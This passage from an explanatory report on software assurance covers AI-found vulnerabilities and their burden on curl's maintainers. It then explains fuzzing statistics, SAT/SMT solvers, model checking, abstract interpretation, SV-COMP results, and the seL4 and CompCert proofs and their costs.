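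By October the totals were much larger. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, and that Anthropic's own scans of open-source software found 5,500 more by October. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* (2026) adds that the partners' figures cover 33 organisations and that over 9,300 patches have come out. If each patch fixed one flaw, about 7% of the total would be fixed. The partners reported these numbers in a survey, and outsiders can't check them.

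The evidence for the open-source scans is better. Anthropic (2026) publishes a dashboard with these counts for 2 November:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Judged valid by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or hypothesis that Claude produced, before anyone sorted the results. The outside firms judged 94.2% of the findings they reviewed to be valid. But they had reviewed only about a sixth of the candidates, and Anthropic prioritizes those that look most severe, so the rest may be less reliable. Anthropic also sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports to maintainers without this outside review.

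The security researcher Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, objected to the May figures because Anthropic had withheld the details behind them and almost none of the flaws had patches. VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, later published its own count in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), which attributes 442 CVEs (entries in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities) to Anthropic. This is good evidence that hundreds of the findings were real. However, the 442 are only about 0.5% of the CVEs published in 2026, and VulnCheck knows of attackers exploiting just two of the 442.

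The number of fixes is less clear. Anthropic's public ledger of individual findings marks 217 as fixed, while its dashboard counts 629 as patched. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found a similar mismatch in September and suspected that people were not checking the ledger closely enough. He also found that, among findings whose severity both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical and the maintainers 51.3%.

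### The load on maintainers

Maintainers have to confirm each report, judge how serious it is, write a patch, work out which versions have the flaw, and publish an advisory. According to Anthropic, some have asked it to slow down because they need more time to design patches.

Curl, a tool and library for transferring data over the internet, shows how quickly the load has grown. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, estimates that it has 30 billion installations. In *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026), he announced that the project would stop paying for vulnerability reports at the end of January, in the hope of receiving fewer bad ones. The programme had paid over $100,000 and led to the discovery of 87 confirmed vulnerabilities.

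Bad reports became rare that spring, but accurate ones arrived faster than the maintainers could comfortably handle. In his *Daniel's week* email of 18 May 2026, Stenberg wrote that the project had received 18 reports in 24 hours, as many as it used to get in two months. *The pressure* (Stenberg, 2026) put the average at more than one a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. The project then refused all vulnerability reports throughout July, as Stenberg had announced in *curl summer of bliss* (2026). Since 26 October it has handled less serious reports in public, partly so that outsiders can help. It still keeps serious reports private because attackers can read the public ones too.

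Many reports describe real bugs that are not vulnerabilities. In May, a Mythos scan of curl listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Stenberg and his team accepted one as a low-severity vulnerability and judged three to be false alarms and one an ordinary bug. In June, a Trail of Bits engineer working with OpenAI spent a week on the code and reported 22 issues. The curl team treated one as a confirmed vulnerability, according to Stenberg's *Daniel's week* email of 12 June 2026.

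In November curl received 45 vulnerability reports at once from OSS Scanner, a service that Anthropic offers to open-source projects. Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* says the maintainers initially judged five to be low-severity vulnerabilities, 36 to be ordinary bugs, three not to be bugs, and one to be completely wrong. That last one proposed a patch that would have introduced the flaw it warned about. Thus 41 of the 45 reports (91%) identified a real problem, but only five (11%) identified a vulnerability, partly because curl had recently raised its standard for what counts as one.

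Anthropic's 94.2% validity rate also includes reports that maintainers can't use, such as bugs that someone else has already reported and bugs that the maintainer is unlikely to fix. VulnCheck found that the number of duplicates in the ledger rose from 2 in early September to more than 1,650 in early November. A backlog makes duplicates more likely, because other people can find the same bug while a report waits. As of September, according to Garrity, maintainers had patched 18 of the published findings before Anthropic reported them.

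A few of the patches OSS Scanner suggested were almost exactly right, but more often a curl maintainer had to read a long report and write the fix. Stenberg notes that AI tools tend to find bugs that no user has run into. Fixing them still improves the code. In the eight to ten months before the Mythos scan, other AI tools had led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in curl.

### What a clean search establishes

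When a search finds nothing, testers can sometimes put a limit on how often the program fails. Suppose it fails on a fraction p of the inputs it will meet in use. If a tester draws n inputs independently from that same population, the chance that all n pass is (1 − p)^n. To find the limit, the tester sets this chance to 5% and solves for p:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ ln(20)/n ≈ 3/n.

After a million tests without a failure, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the program fails on at most about 3 inputs in a million. If the true rate were higher, a run with no failures would have had less than a 5% chance. Very low failure rates take far more testing to demonstrate. Aviation regulators expect catastrophic failures to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. By the same calculation, showing this by testing alone would take about 3 billion failure-free hours, or 342,000 years.

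The bound does not hold against an attacker, who chooses the inputs. Ordinary programs that use the heartbeat feature state the true length of their messages. A server with the Heartbleed flaw could answer a billion of these messages correctly, and the tester could rightly conclude that it fails on at most 3 ordinary messages in a billion. An attacker states a false length every time, so the server fails on all of the attacker's messages.

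A clean fuzzing result shows only that this fuzzer, with these seeds and checks, found nothing in the time it had. Even a billion clean tests don't show that the failure rate in normal use is below 3 in a billion. A coverage-guided fuzzer builds each input from earlier ones, so the tests are not independent, and it favours strange inputs over the ones that users send. This preference makes fuzzing better at finding flaws that an attacker could use.

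A stronger tool may find bugs that earlier tools missed. Before the Mythos scan, curl had undergone years of fuzzing, static analysis, paid audits and searches by several AI tools. Mythos found one minor vulnerability in about 178,000 lines. But *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (Stenberg, 2026) announced that the October release would fix 22 vulnerabilities, one of them of high severity. Some of the 22 may be in code written after the May scan, but the scan's short list of findings was clearly weak evidence that few bugs remained. By November the project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026.

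Bugs found by more than one searcher give a rough estimate of how many remain. Suppose one searcher finds 30 bugs and another finds 20, with six in common. The second has found a fifth of the first one's bugs. If it has also found a fifth of all bugs, there are about 100 in total. The two have found 44 different bugs between them, so about 56 remain. Biologists use the same method to estimate fish populations, by marking some fish and seeing how many they catch again. The method assumes that every bug is equally easy to find and that the searchers work independently. In practice, both tend to find the easy bugs, especially if they use the same model, so the estimate is usually too low.

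## Proof tools that run without human guidance

Some tools can prove, without a person writing any of the proof, that a program never fails in a particular way. The user supplies the program and the property to check, and the tool returns a proof or a failing input, or runs out of time without an answer. Most of these tools turn the question into a formula and pass it to a solver.

### From a program to a formula

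The formula describes a failing run. For the original midpoint function, it requires all of the following to be true:

- 0 ≤ a ≤ b
- s is the 32-bit sum of a and b
- m is half of s, as the computer calculates it
- m is less than a or greater than b

The last line negates the property that the midpoint lies between the two numbers. If some values make all four lines true, the formula is satisfiable, and those values are a failing input, such as a = b = 1,500,000,000. If no values do, the formula is unsatisfiable, and no input makes the program violate the property. The formula for the repaired midpoint, `a + (b − a) / 2`, is unsatisfiable. The tool therefore proves the property for about 2.3 billion billion pairs without running the function on any of them.

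When a program assigns to the same variable twice, the tool gives each value its own name, so `x = x + 1` becomes x₂ = x₁ + 1. Each equation inside an `if` applies only when the program takes that branch. Symbolic execution builds a separate formula for every path, but this method builds one formula for all of them. It avoids listing a billion paths but gives the solver a harder formula.

### How solvers search

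A SAT solver works on formulas in which every variable is either true or false. A 32-bit number becomes 32 such variables, and addition becomes a set of conditions on them. The solver guesses the value of one variable, works out which other values must follow, and repeats this until it has satisfied every condition or reached a contradiction.

Modern solvers also learn from each contradiction, using a method called conflict-driven clause learning. Suppose a formula requires q and r to be true whenever p is true, but forbids them from both being true. After guessing values for 20 unrelated variables, the solver guesses that p is true and reaches a contradiction. It traces the contradiction back to p alone and adds a new condition, "p is false". Without that condition, it could reach the same contradiction once for each of the 1,048,576 combinations of values for the other 20 variables. When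 the solver reaches a contradiction that doesn't depend on any guess, it has proved the formula unsatisfiable. No known method is fast on every formula, and most researchers believe that none exists.

An SMT solver combines this search with rules for numbers, arrays and text. It can treat "x < y" as a single true-or-false variable whose value the SAT solver sets. If the SAT solver makes x < y, y < z and z < x all true, the arithmetic part rejects the combination, and the SMT solver adds a constraint that the three can't all be true.

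### Access policies at Amazon

Amazon's cloud business uses solvers to check who can access its customers' data. A customer writes a policy made up of "allow" and "deny" statements, and a request succeeds if at least one allow statement matches it and no deny statement does. Suppose a policy allows all requests from organisation 2, but denies requests from network B unless they come from organisation 1. The first statement alone would let organisation 2 in through network B, but the second blocks it. A solver confirms this by searching for a request from organisation 2, through network B, that the whole policy accepts. The formula describing such a request is unsatisfiable, so none exists.

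Backes, Bolignano and colleagues describe Zelkova, the tool that does this, in *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*. They note that its problem is PSPACE-complete, which researchers believe makes it even harder than SAT. Zelkova works in practice partly because policies are short and have no loops. Customers also don't have to write a specification, because Amazon supplies standard questions, such as whether a policy allows public access. Amazon's definition of "public" includes any policy that allows access from more than a set number of internet addresses, according to D’Antoni, Gacek and colleagues (2024) in *Projective Model Counting for IP Addresses in Access Control Policies*.

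Whalen reports in *SAT and SMT Solving at Cloud Scale* that Amazon makes more than a billion solver calls a day. An Amazon article on the University of Washington's website gives about the same number, or roughly 11,600 calls a second, for a single solver, cvc5. These totals don't show that solvers can handle large programs, since they include many quick policy checks. Whalen says large queries about code and hardware are at the limit of what current solvers can do.

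### A counter that never reaches 5

Loops make proofs harder because a program can repeat them any number of times. Suppose x starts at 0 and each step sets it to (x + 2) mod 8, the remainder when x + 2 is divided by 8. We want to prove that x is never 5. A person can list the values x takes, which are 0, 2, 4 and 6 before the cycle repeats, but real systems have far too many states to list.

Bounded model checking looks for a failure within a fixed number of steps. For three steps, the formula requires that x₀ = 0, that each later value follows from the one before, and that at least one of x₀, x₁, x₂ and x₃ is 5. In binary, the last bit of 0 is 0, adding 2 never changes the last bit, and the last bit of 5 is 1, so the solver reaches a contradiction without guessing. This rules out a failure in the first three steps. Those steps happen to visit every state the counter can reach, but the tool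 needs a further argument to prove it.

Induction covers runs of any length. The tool checks that the property holds at the start, and that whenever it holds in one state it also holds in the next. The second check fails here because 3 satisfies the property of not being 5, but leads to 5. The counter never reaches 3, but the query doesn't exclude it. The property is true but not inductive, which means it is too weak to be proved by induction on its own.

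One solution is k-induction, which assumes that the property holds in k consecutive states and checks that it also holds in the next one. The tool checks the first k states separately with bounded model checking.

| k | Run of k states without a 5 that leads to 5 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 1, 3 |
| 3 | 7, 1, 3 |
| 4 | none |

The only run of four states that leads to 5 is 5, 7, 1, 3, and it already contains a 5. The check therefore succeeds at k = 4, and the proof is complete because the first four states are 0, 2, 4 and 6, none of which is 5. Simple k-induction would fail if the counter could also keep its value for a step, because it could then stay at 3 for any number of steps before moving to 5. Some tools avoid this by considering only runs in which all the states are different.

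Another solution is to add the invariant "x is even". It holds at the start, every step preserves it, and it excludes 5. A person can supply this invariant, but IC3, also known as property-directed reachability (PDR), can find it automatically. Aaron Bradley published the method in 2011.

IC3 starts from the state that broke the induction, 3 (011 in binary). It confirms that the counter can't get from 0 to 3 in one step, then tries to exclude similar states too by dropping bits from the description. It can't drop the last bit, because the description would then cover either the starting state, 0, or the next state, 2. It can drop the first two, leaving "the last bit is 1", which describes 1, 3, 5 and 7. Excluding these leaves the even numbers. IC3 then checks that every step from an even number leads to another even number, which completes the proof. In a larger system, it repeats this process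 many times and builds the invariant from many small conditions. Chip designers use the same methods on circuits.

### Bounded proofs of real code

Delmas, Hassan and colleagues (2026) show in *Kani* how much difference an invariant can make. They applied Kani, Amazon's open-source model checker for the programming language Rust, to a function from Firecracker, the software that isolates customers' programs from one another in Amazon's Lambda service. The function finds the greatest common divisor of two 64-bit numbers, a and b, by repeatedly replacing them with b and the remainder of a divided by b until b is 0.

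The loop runs at most 93 times, so Kani can replace it with 94 copies of its body. Kani also checks that no input makes the loop run longer than the copies allow, so a limit set too low produces an error. A successful result would have covered every input, but the solver had not finished after an hour.

The team then wrote an invariant stating that `a` stays positive and that every round preserves the common divisors. With it, Kani finished in 0.54 seconds but proved only that the result is positive. The more useful property, that the result divides both inputs, follows from the invariant, but the solver Z3 couldn't complete that step automatically.

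Amazon's engineers usually check one function at a time. They write a harness, which resembles a unit test but leaves the inputs open, and the checker covers all inputs up to the loop limit. An Amazon engineer interviewed by ETAPS (2025), a European software conference, says these proofs are stored beside the source code and rerun on every change. *Model checking boot code from AWS data centers* (2018) reports a proof of memory safety for the first code that runs when Amazon's servers start. Tautschnig and Tuttle describe four years of similar work on encryption code, boot loaders and an operating system for small devices. More recently, a project to verify Rust's standard library has used Kani to check more than 16,000 harnesses on each code change. Delmas and colleagues also report that Kani found eleven bugs that testing and fuzzing had missed in industrial projects.

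Kolyakov, Calvo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Harnesses, Default Checks, Limited Coverage*, studied 2,005 such proofs in 24 open-source projects, several of them Amazon's. The median harness had only seven lines. When the researchers ran the proofs, 97.2% finished within the limits on time and memory, and the median proof covered 98% of the code within its scope. The success rate is high partly because engineers rarely keep a proof that doesn't finish. Proofs covered a smaller share of the code in larger projects.

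The guarantees are conditional. Kolyakov and colleagues found that 63% of the harnesses restrict the inputs, 54% set loop limits, and 31.2% replace some functions with simplified versions. *Verifying the Rust Standard Library* (2026) points out that engineers may restrict input size so that the loop checks pass, in which case the proof does not cover larger inputs.

*Do Unit Proofs Work?* (2025) measured how well the method finds known bugs. The researchers recreated 89 memory errors and followed a fixed procedure to write harnesses for the affected code. The harnesses exposed 66 of the errors, and raising the loop limits exposed eight more. The checker missed ten of the remaining 15 because it ran out of memory. The harnesses also revealed 19 previously unknown errors.

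### Ranges instead of exact values

Abstract interpretation, which Patrick and Radhia Cousot developed in the 1970s, avoids unrolling loops by giving up exact values. The simplest version tracks only the range of each numeric variable. Suppose i starts at 0 and a loop adds 1 to it while i is less than 1,000,000. After one round the range is 0 to 1, and after two it is 0 to 2, so at that rate the analysis would need a million rounds.

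The analyser instead replaces the growing upper limit with infinity, a step called widening. It then applies the loop condition, which limits i to 999,999 inside the loop and therefore to 1,000,000 after the addition. Another round doesn't change this range, so the analysis stops, having proved in a few rounds that i can't overflow.

For the counter that adds 2, widening gives the range 0 to 7, because 7 is the largest possible remainder. The range contains 5, so the analyser raises a false alarm, as sound analysers often do. An analyser that also tracks whether each number is odd or even proves the property immediately. IC3 derived that condition from a failed proof, but the designer of an abstract interpreter has to choose in advance which kinds of facts it can track. Some methods for verifying neural networks also pass ranges through a calculation.

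The best-known success of abstract interpretation is Astrée, which researchers in Paris began building in 2001. According to École Normale Supérieure's *The Astrée Static Analyzer*, in November 2003 Astrée proved that the main flight-control software of the Airbus A340 has no run-time errors, such as division by zero, overflow, or reading outside an array. It analysed 132,000 lines of C in 80 minutes on an ordinary PC, with no false alarms. Its developers then extended it to the A380's flight-control software, which has a million lines according to Cousot (2007). Airbus began using it on that software at the end of 2004, a few months before the aircraft's first flight.

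General-purpose analysers typically raise false alarms on 10% to 20% of a program's basic operations. Astrée's developers avoided this by adding facts about the calculations that aircraft use. One example is a digital filter, which smooths a signal by combining new readings with its own earlier outputs. It adds 1.5 times one earlier output and subtracts 0.7 times another. If the analyser tracks only a range from −M to M for the outputs, these two terms alone could reach 2.2M, so the range grows on every round. Astrée's special rule for filters proves that the output in this example stays between −1,327.05 and 1,327.05.

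Although each analysis runs automatically, Astrée needed a lot of human preparation. *Experimental Assessment of Astrée on Safety-Critical Avionics Software*, by the Airbus engineers Souyris and Delmas, reports that users had to fine-tune the analysis to remove the last false alarms. Astrée also accepted only programs without recursion (functions that call themselves) or dynamic memory allocation (requesting memory while the program runs). Proving that a program has no run-time errors doesn't show that it flies the aircraft correctly, because it can calculate the wrong rudder angle without causing one.

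### Where automatic proofs break down

Multiplication and division of unknown numbers make proofs hard to automate even for short programs, as in the proof about common divisors. Suppose we want to find two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is n, a fixed number of several hundred digits. The formula takes one line, but solving it means factoring n, and much of today's encryption relies on nobody being able to do that quickly. For whole numbers of unlimited size, no algorithm can solve all equations that involve multiplication.

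Concurrent software is hard to verify because the tool must account for every order in which threads can interleave their steps. The French research agency (ANR) funded AstréeA, a version of Astrée for software that runs several tasks at once, and Airbus supplied 1.6 million lines of such code. According to ANR's *INS*, after four years AstréeA could analyse all of it, but it raised many alarms.

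Programs that build complicated structures out of pointers (variables that hold memory addresses) are also hard for bounded checkers to handle. The Rust Foundation's *How the Rust Standard Library Verification Contest Scaled Past Manual Proof Engineering* recommends bounded checking for simpler code and other tools for data structures that use many pointers.

A proof can also stop working after an edit that doesn't change what the program does. In *Quantifying SMT Solver Instability for Formal Verification*, Evans, Hansen and Shorter (2026) shuffled the order of conditions in queries from real tools, a change that can't affect the right answer. They called a query unstable if its solving times varied by at least as much as their average, or if the solver timed out on some orderings but not others. With the solver Z3, 8% of randomly chosen queries from bounded model checking were unstable.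 The share was 29% among hard queries, which had timed out on at least one of two solvers. Some queries took nearly 16 minutes in their original order and almost no time in another.

The other solver, cvc5, was unstable on only 9% of the hard queries, mainly because it timed out on nearly all of them in any order. *Tunable Automation in Automated Program Verification* (2025) found that giving the solver more background facts made proofs slightly less stable in most of the four projects it tested.

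Amazon's Zelkova treats a policy as public if the solver runs out of time. If a new solver version times out on a query that the old one could answer, customers can lose access to their own data without having changed anything. When Amazon tested cvc5 as a replacement for its predecessor, each solver answered some queries that the other couldn't. Amazon kept both and uses whichever answers first.

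### How many programs the tools can handle

The yearly Competition on Software Verification, SV-COMP, gives the broadest measure of what automatic tools can do. In 2026 it had 36,402 tasks in C, each consisting of a program and a property. Beyer and Strejček (2026), in *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB*, report that each tool had 15 minutes of processor time and 15 GB of memory per task. A correct proof earned two points and a correctly found bug one. A false alarm cost 16 points, and a wrong proof cost 32. These are the results for the top-ranked tool in each category:

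| Category | Tasks | Winner | Solved | False alarms | Wrong proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory safety | 4,145 | Symbiotic | 92% | 0 | 2 |
| Termination | 2,146 | PROTON | 83% | 1 | 0 |
| Integer overflow | 8,218 | UParalizer | 82% | 0 | 0 |
| Concurrent programs | 3,124 | Deagle | 80% | 1 | 3 |
| Reaching a forbidden point | 14,375 | CPAchecker | 56% | 2 | 0 |
| Real software systems | 4,394 | Mopsa | 44% | 0 | 0 |

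The ranking leaves out tools that no team actively supports. Two of these, VeriAbs and VeriAbsL, scored higher than CPAchecker in the category that tests whether a program can reach a forbidden point. Of the three top-ranked tools across all categories, CPAchecker solved the most tasks, 21,632, or 59% of the total. It raised four false alarms and produced no wrong proofs, so fewer than one in 5,000 of its answers was wrong. When a leading tool gives an answer, it is nearly always right, but often it gives none. In the concurrency category, however, the third-placed tool produced 22 wrong proofs and 44 false alarms.

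For many tasks, a tool also has to produce a witness, which is evidence for its answer that a separate program can check. ESBMC-kind, which uses k-induction, came second in the category that tests whether a program can reach a forbidden point. It solved 7,273 tasks with no wrong answers and gave the right answer on another 2,456, but no checker confirmed its witnesses for those. Including them, it answered more tasks correctly than CPAchecker. The witnesses probably went unconfirmed because k-induction can prove a property without finding an invariant, which leaves less evidence for a checker to use.

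The tools did worst on real software, including Linux device drivers and one of Amazon's C libraries. The percentages may overstate the tools' ability, because the tasks are public and teams can adjust their tools to them beforehand. But a company can give a difficult proof far more than 15 minutes, and its engineers can supply the invariants that a tool fails to find.

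## Machine-checked proofs of whole programs

Automatic tools often fail on a program because they can't find the right invariant. A person can supply the invariants and guide the hard steps of the proof, which makes it possible to prove that a whole program meets its specification, not only that it avoids certain kinds of failure.

### A loop proved by hand

A precondition is what must be true before a piece of code runs, and a postcondition is what must be true afterwards. This code adds up the whole numbers from 1 to n:

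```
s = 0
i = 0
while i < n:
    i = i + 1
    s = s + i
```

The precondition is that n is a whole number of at least 0. The postcondition is s = n(n + 1)/2, so for n = 4 the result should be 10. The proof needs a loop invariant, here s = i(i + 1)/2 and 0 ≤ i ≤ n.

1. Before the first round, s and i are both 0, so the invariant holds.
2. Suppose it holds and the loop runs once more. The new i is i + 1, which is at most n because the loop runs only while i < n. The new s is i(i + 1)/2 + (i + 1), which equals (i + 1)(i + 2)/2. That is the invariant again, with i + 1 in place of i.
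3. When the loop stops, i is not less than n. The invariant says that i is at most n, so i = n and s = n(n + 1)/2.

The loop does stop, because n − i starts at n and falls by 1 each round.

Like Bentley's, this proof wrongly assumes that integers have no upper limit. With 32-bit signed integers, the result fits when n = 65,535 (2,147,450,880) but overflows when n = 65,536 (2,147,516,416). The precondition must therefore also require n ≤ 65,535.

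A precondition, a piece of code and a postcondition make up a Hoare triple, named after the computer scientist Tony Hoare. Triples let people prove a large program correct one function at a time. Whoever calls a function has to prove its precondition, and can then rely on its postcondition without reading its code. Shared data makes this harder, because every function that could write to a shared list has to preserve any invariant about it.

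### Solvers and proof assistants

Dafny, Verus and SPARK are verification-aware languages, in which programmers write these conditions next to the code. Dafny is a language of its own, Verus extends Rust, and SPARK is based on Ada. The tool turns the conditions into proof obligations, which are formulas that must be true if the program is correct, and passes them to an SMT solver. For the loop above, one obligation is step 2. If the solver proves every obligation, the programmer has nothing more to do. If it can't prove one, the code may be wrong, the invariant may be too weak, or the solver may need a hint.

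In a proof assistant, a person builds the proof with commands such as "use induction on n", and the software shows what remains to be proved. The proof kernel then checks the finished proof. Building a proof this way takes more work than using an automated solver, but the person can use any mathematical argument, and nobody has to trust a solver.

Leonardo de Moura, who created the solver Z3, began the proof assistant Lean in 2013. According to a presentation by Lean's developers, Z3 helped Microsoft catch thousands of bugs, but its proofs of whole programs broke after minor edits. Solvers and proof assistants now overlap. For example, Velvet is a verifier in the style of Dafny that runs inside Lean. In the developers' preliminary tests, it was faster than Dafny on 24 of 27 benchmarks, after an earlier version had been about three times slower.

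### Refinement

A postcondition works well for a function that computes one result, but an operating system runs indefinitely and takes requests in any order, so its specification has to describe its behaviour over time. One way is to model both the specification and the program as state machines. The program refines the specification if the specification allows everything the program can do.

To prove this, a person defines which states of the program correspond to which states of the specification. The proof then shows that for every step the program can take from a state, the specification can take a step from the corresponding state so that the two new states also correspond, which makes correspondence an invariant.

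Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, used refinement to verify an operating-system kernel, the part of the system that has unlimited access to the hardware. Their scheduler, which chooses the thread to run next, has three descriptions:

- The abstract specification allows any thread that is ready to run, or an idle thread that does nothing.
- The executable specification searches queues of threads from the highest priority down and takes the first one that is ready.
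- The C code does the same with linked lists and packed bits.

Suppose threads A and B are ready, A has the higher priority, and thread C is waiting for input. The abstract specification allows A, B or the idle thread. The executable specification picks A, so the steps match. If a bug made it pick C, no abstract step would match, and the proof would fail. But the abstract specification doesn't include priorities, so a scheduler that always chose the idle thread would satisfy it too.

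Klein and colleagues proved in two stages that the C code refines the abstract specification. They showed that the executable specification refines the abstract one and that the C code refines the executable one. Any precondition and postcondition proved for the abstract specification therefore also hold for the C code. Proving them for the abstract specification takes less work because it is about a third of the size of the code and uses sets and trees where the code uses pointers.

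### What the seL4 proof covers

seL4 is a microkernel, which means that its designers moved everything they could out of the kernel. Device drivers and file systems run as ordinary programs. In 2009 it had 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly code. The team finished the proof in Isabelle on 29 July 2009, according to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News*.

If the assumptions hold, the kernel never crashes, never enters an infinite loop, and never reads through a null pointer or past the end of a buffer. The proof holds whatever user programs do, so it covers malicious ones. It depends on more than 150 invariants, one of which is that if a token for replying to a thread exists anywhere in memory, that thread is waiting for a reply.

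The 2009 proof stopped at the C source code. It assumed that the compiler, the assembly code, the handling of the processor's caches, and the hardware were correct. It also left out about 1,200 lines that start the kernel, so Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, counted 7,500 lines of C as verified.

Researchers have since added proofs of integrity (a program can't change data without permission) and confidentiality (it can't learn data without permission). On some processors, a separate tool also proves that the compiled machine code does what the C code does, so nobody has to trust the compiler. The seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations*, Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* and the Foundation's news page together give this picture for the most fully verified version on each type of processor:

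| Processor | C code meets specification | Integrity and confidentiality | Machine code matches C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm | yes | yes | yes |
| 64-bit RISC-V | yes | yes | yes |
| 64-bit Arm | yes | yes | no |
| 64-bit x86 | yes | no | no |

The proofs still cover only a single processor core, although most computers now have several. Heiser (2026) adds in *seL4* that the proofs can't rule out timing channels, in which one program learns a secret from how long another takes.

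A verified kernel can still crash because of a bug in a part that the proof assumes to be correct. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) describes such a bug in every earlier version for 32-bit Arm. A program could request cache maintenance on a page of memory that was no longer in use. The kernel didn't check for this, and the resulting fault crashed the whole system. Verified versions had the bug too, because the proof assumes that cache operations work. The danger was limited because triggering the bug required permissions that the two standard frameworks for building on seL4 don't give to their components. The next release followed an audit of the code outside the proofs, and Anthropic reported a number of the problems fixed in that release.

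### What the seL4 proof cost

The seL4 kernel took 2.2 person-years to design and write, including a prototype in Haskell. The proof took about 20 person-years, of which about 9 went into tools and libraries that other projects could reuse and 11 into seL4 itself. The proof was 200,000 lines long, or about 23 lines for each line of C. At 11 person-years for 8,700 lines of C, the team verified three or four lines per working day, whereas a code reviewer might read 1,200 lines a day. Klein and colleagues expected the proof of a second, similar kernel to take only 6 person-years.

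The step from the abstract to the executable specification took 8 person-years, about 80% of it spent establishing invariants, while the step down to C took less than 3 person-years.

The verification also found 144 defects in the C code. Student projects and work on a version for x86 processors had already found 16 before verification began in earnest. Many of the 144 were typos or misreadings of the specification, but they could often crash the kernel or open a security hole. In one case, the interrupt hardware returned 255 to signal that no interrupt was waiting, but one line of code checked for 0.

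According to Heiser, the current kernel has 10,000 to 12,000 lines of code, and its proofs have well over a million. The ratio of proof to code is now roughly 100 to 1, partly because the proofs cover more properties and processors.

### A verified compiler and a test of it

A proof about source code may not hold for the compiled code if the compiler is faulty. CompCert is a C compiler that Xavier Leroy and colleagues verified in the proof assistant Coq, now called Rocq. The main theorem, stated in CompCert's *Context and motivations*, is that if the compiler produces code without reporting an error, that code's observable behaviour is one the source program allows. The compiler may still reject a valid program.

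The correctness proof for the CompCert C compiler is another chain of refinements. *Verifying a compiler* (Leroy, 2011) shows ten translation steps from C to assembly code. For example, one step moves side effects out of expressions, and another assigns variables to the processor's registers. By then, the proof had taken 50,000 lines of Coq and four person-years. The compiler can produce code for Arm, PowerPC, RISC-V and x86 processors (CompCert, 2025).

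*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) compared CompCert with ordinary compilers using Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. Csmith avoids operations whose results the C standard leaves open, so each program has only one correct output. The researchers compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the outputs. If one output differed from the rest, the compiler responsible was probably wrong.

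Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs to the developers of 11 compilers, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others. One version of GCC compiled a comparison so that 1 counted as greater than 255.

CompCert's wrong-code bugs were in its front end, which the proof did not yet cover. This function triggered one of the six:

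```
int bar (unsigned x) {
    return -1 <= (1 && x);
}
```

The expression `1 && x` is either 0 or 1, and −1 is less than both, so the function should always return 1. The code CompCert generated returned 0, which is the answer if the computer reads −1 as the unsigned number 4,294,967,295.

Csmith also exposed a gap in CompCert's description of the PowerPC processor. The description left out the size limit on a number inside an instruction, so CompCert could produce an instruction that doesn't exist, even though its proof was valid. The assembler, which turns assembly code into machine code, rejected the instruction.

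CompCert's developers then extended the proof to more of the front end. Yang and colleagues tested the development version of early 2011 for about six CPU-years and found no programs that it compiled incorrectly. They had found bugs in the optimising stages of every other compiler they tested, but none in CompCert's. This is some of the best evidence that proofs prevent real bugs, because the testers were trying hard to find them. However, the test programs Csmith generated didn't use floating-point numbers, strings, recursion or dynamic memory allocation.

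### Cryptography and privacy

Cryptographic code suits this kind of proof because the routines are short and published standards already define the correct result. Testing works poorly on these routines because a mistake in carrying a digit between two parts of a very large number may affect only one input in billions.

Microsoft has rewritten SymCrypt, its core cryptographic library, in Rust, and is verifying the new code in Lean. A tool called Aeneas translates each Rust function into a mathematical function in Lean, and people then prove that function correct. Engineers write ordinary Rust, including versions tuned for particular processors. Aeneas is part of the trusted base, because a proof about a wrong translation would not show that the original code is correct. Son Ho, who works on the project, says in the Lean presentation that his team verifies code faster than it can write it.

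Amazon uses a verified program called SampCert in AWS Clean Rooms, a service that lets companies analyse their combined data without showing one another the records. SampCert generates the random noise that differential privacy adds to statistics so that they reveal very little about any one person. Small errors in the noise can ruin this protection. Computers store fractions with limited precision, so some noisy results may be possible for one true value and impossible for another. An attacker who sees such a result can rule out the second value, even though the noise looks random in ordinary tests.

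SampCert avoids this by drawing whole numbers. Its proof, which is more than 12,000 lines of Lean, shows that these numbers follow the intended probability distributions exactly. For one of the two distributions, SampCert is more than twice as fast as diffprivlib, an unverified library. The trusted base includes a custom tool that translates the Lean program into the code that Amazon runs.

### Why so little software has such a proof

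Verified programs are tiny compared with most of the software people use. This table applies seL4's rate of 11 person-years for 8,700 lines to three larger programs:

| Program | Lines | Size relative to seL4 | Proof effort at seL4's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| curl | 178,000 | 20 times | 225 person-years |
| Bun, before its port to Rust | 535,496 | 62 times | 677 person-years |
| Linux kernel 7.4 | 31.4 million | 3,600 times | 39,700 person-years |

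The estimates are probably too low, because proof effort, according to Heiser, grows with the square of the specification's size. If Linux's specification were 3,600 times as large as seL4's, and nobody could divide the proof, the work would take more than 140 million person-years. Dividing a system into ten independent modules of equal size would cut the effort to a tenth at best. Linux would gain a lot from this because it has many separate drivers, while seL4 gained little because its functions depend heavily on one another.

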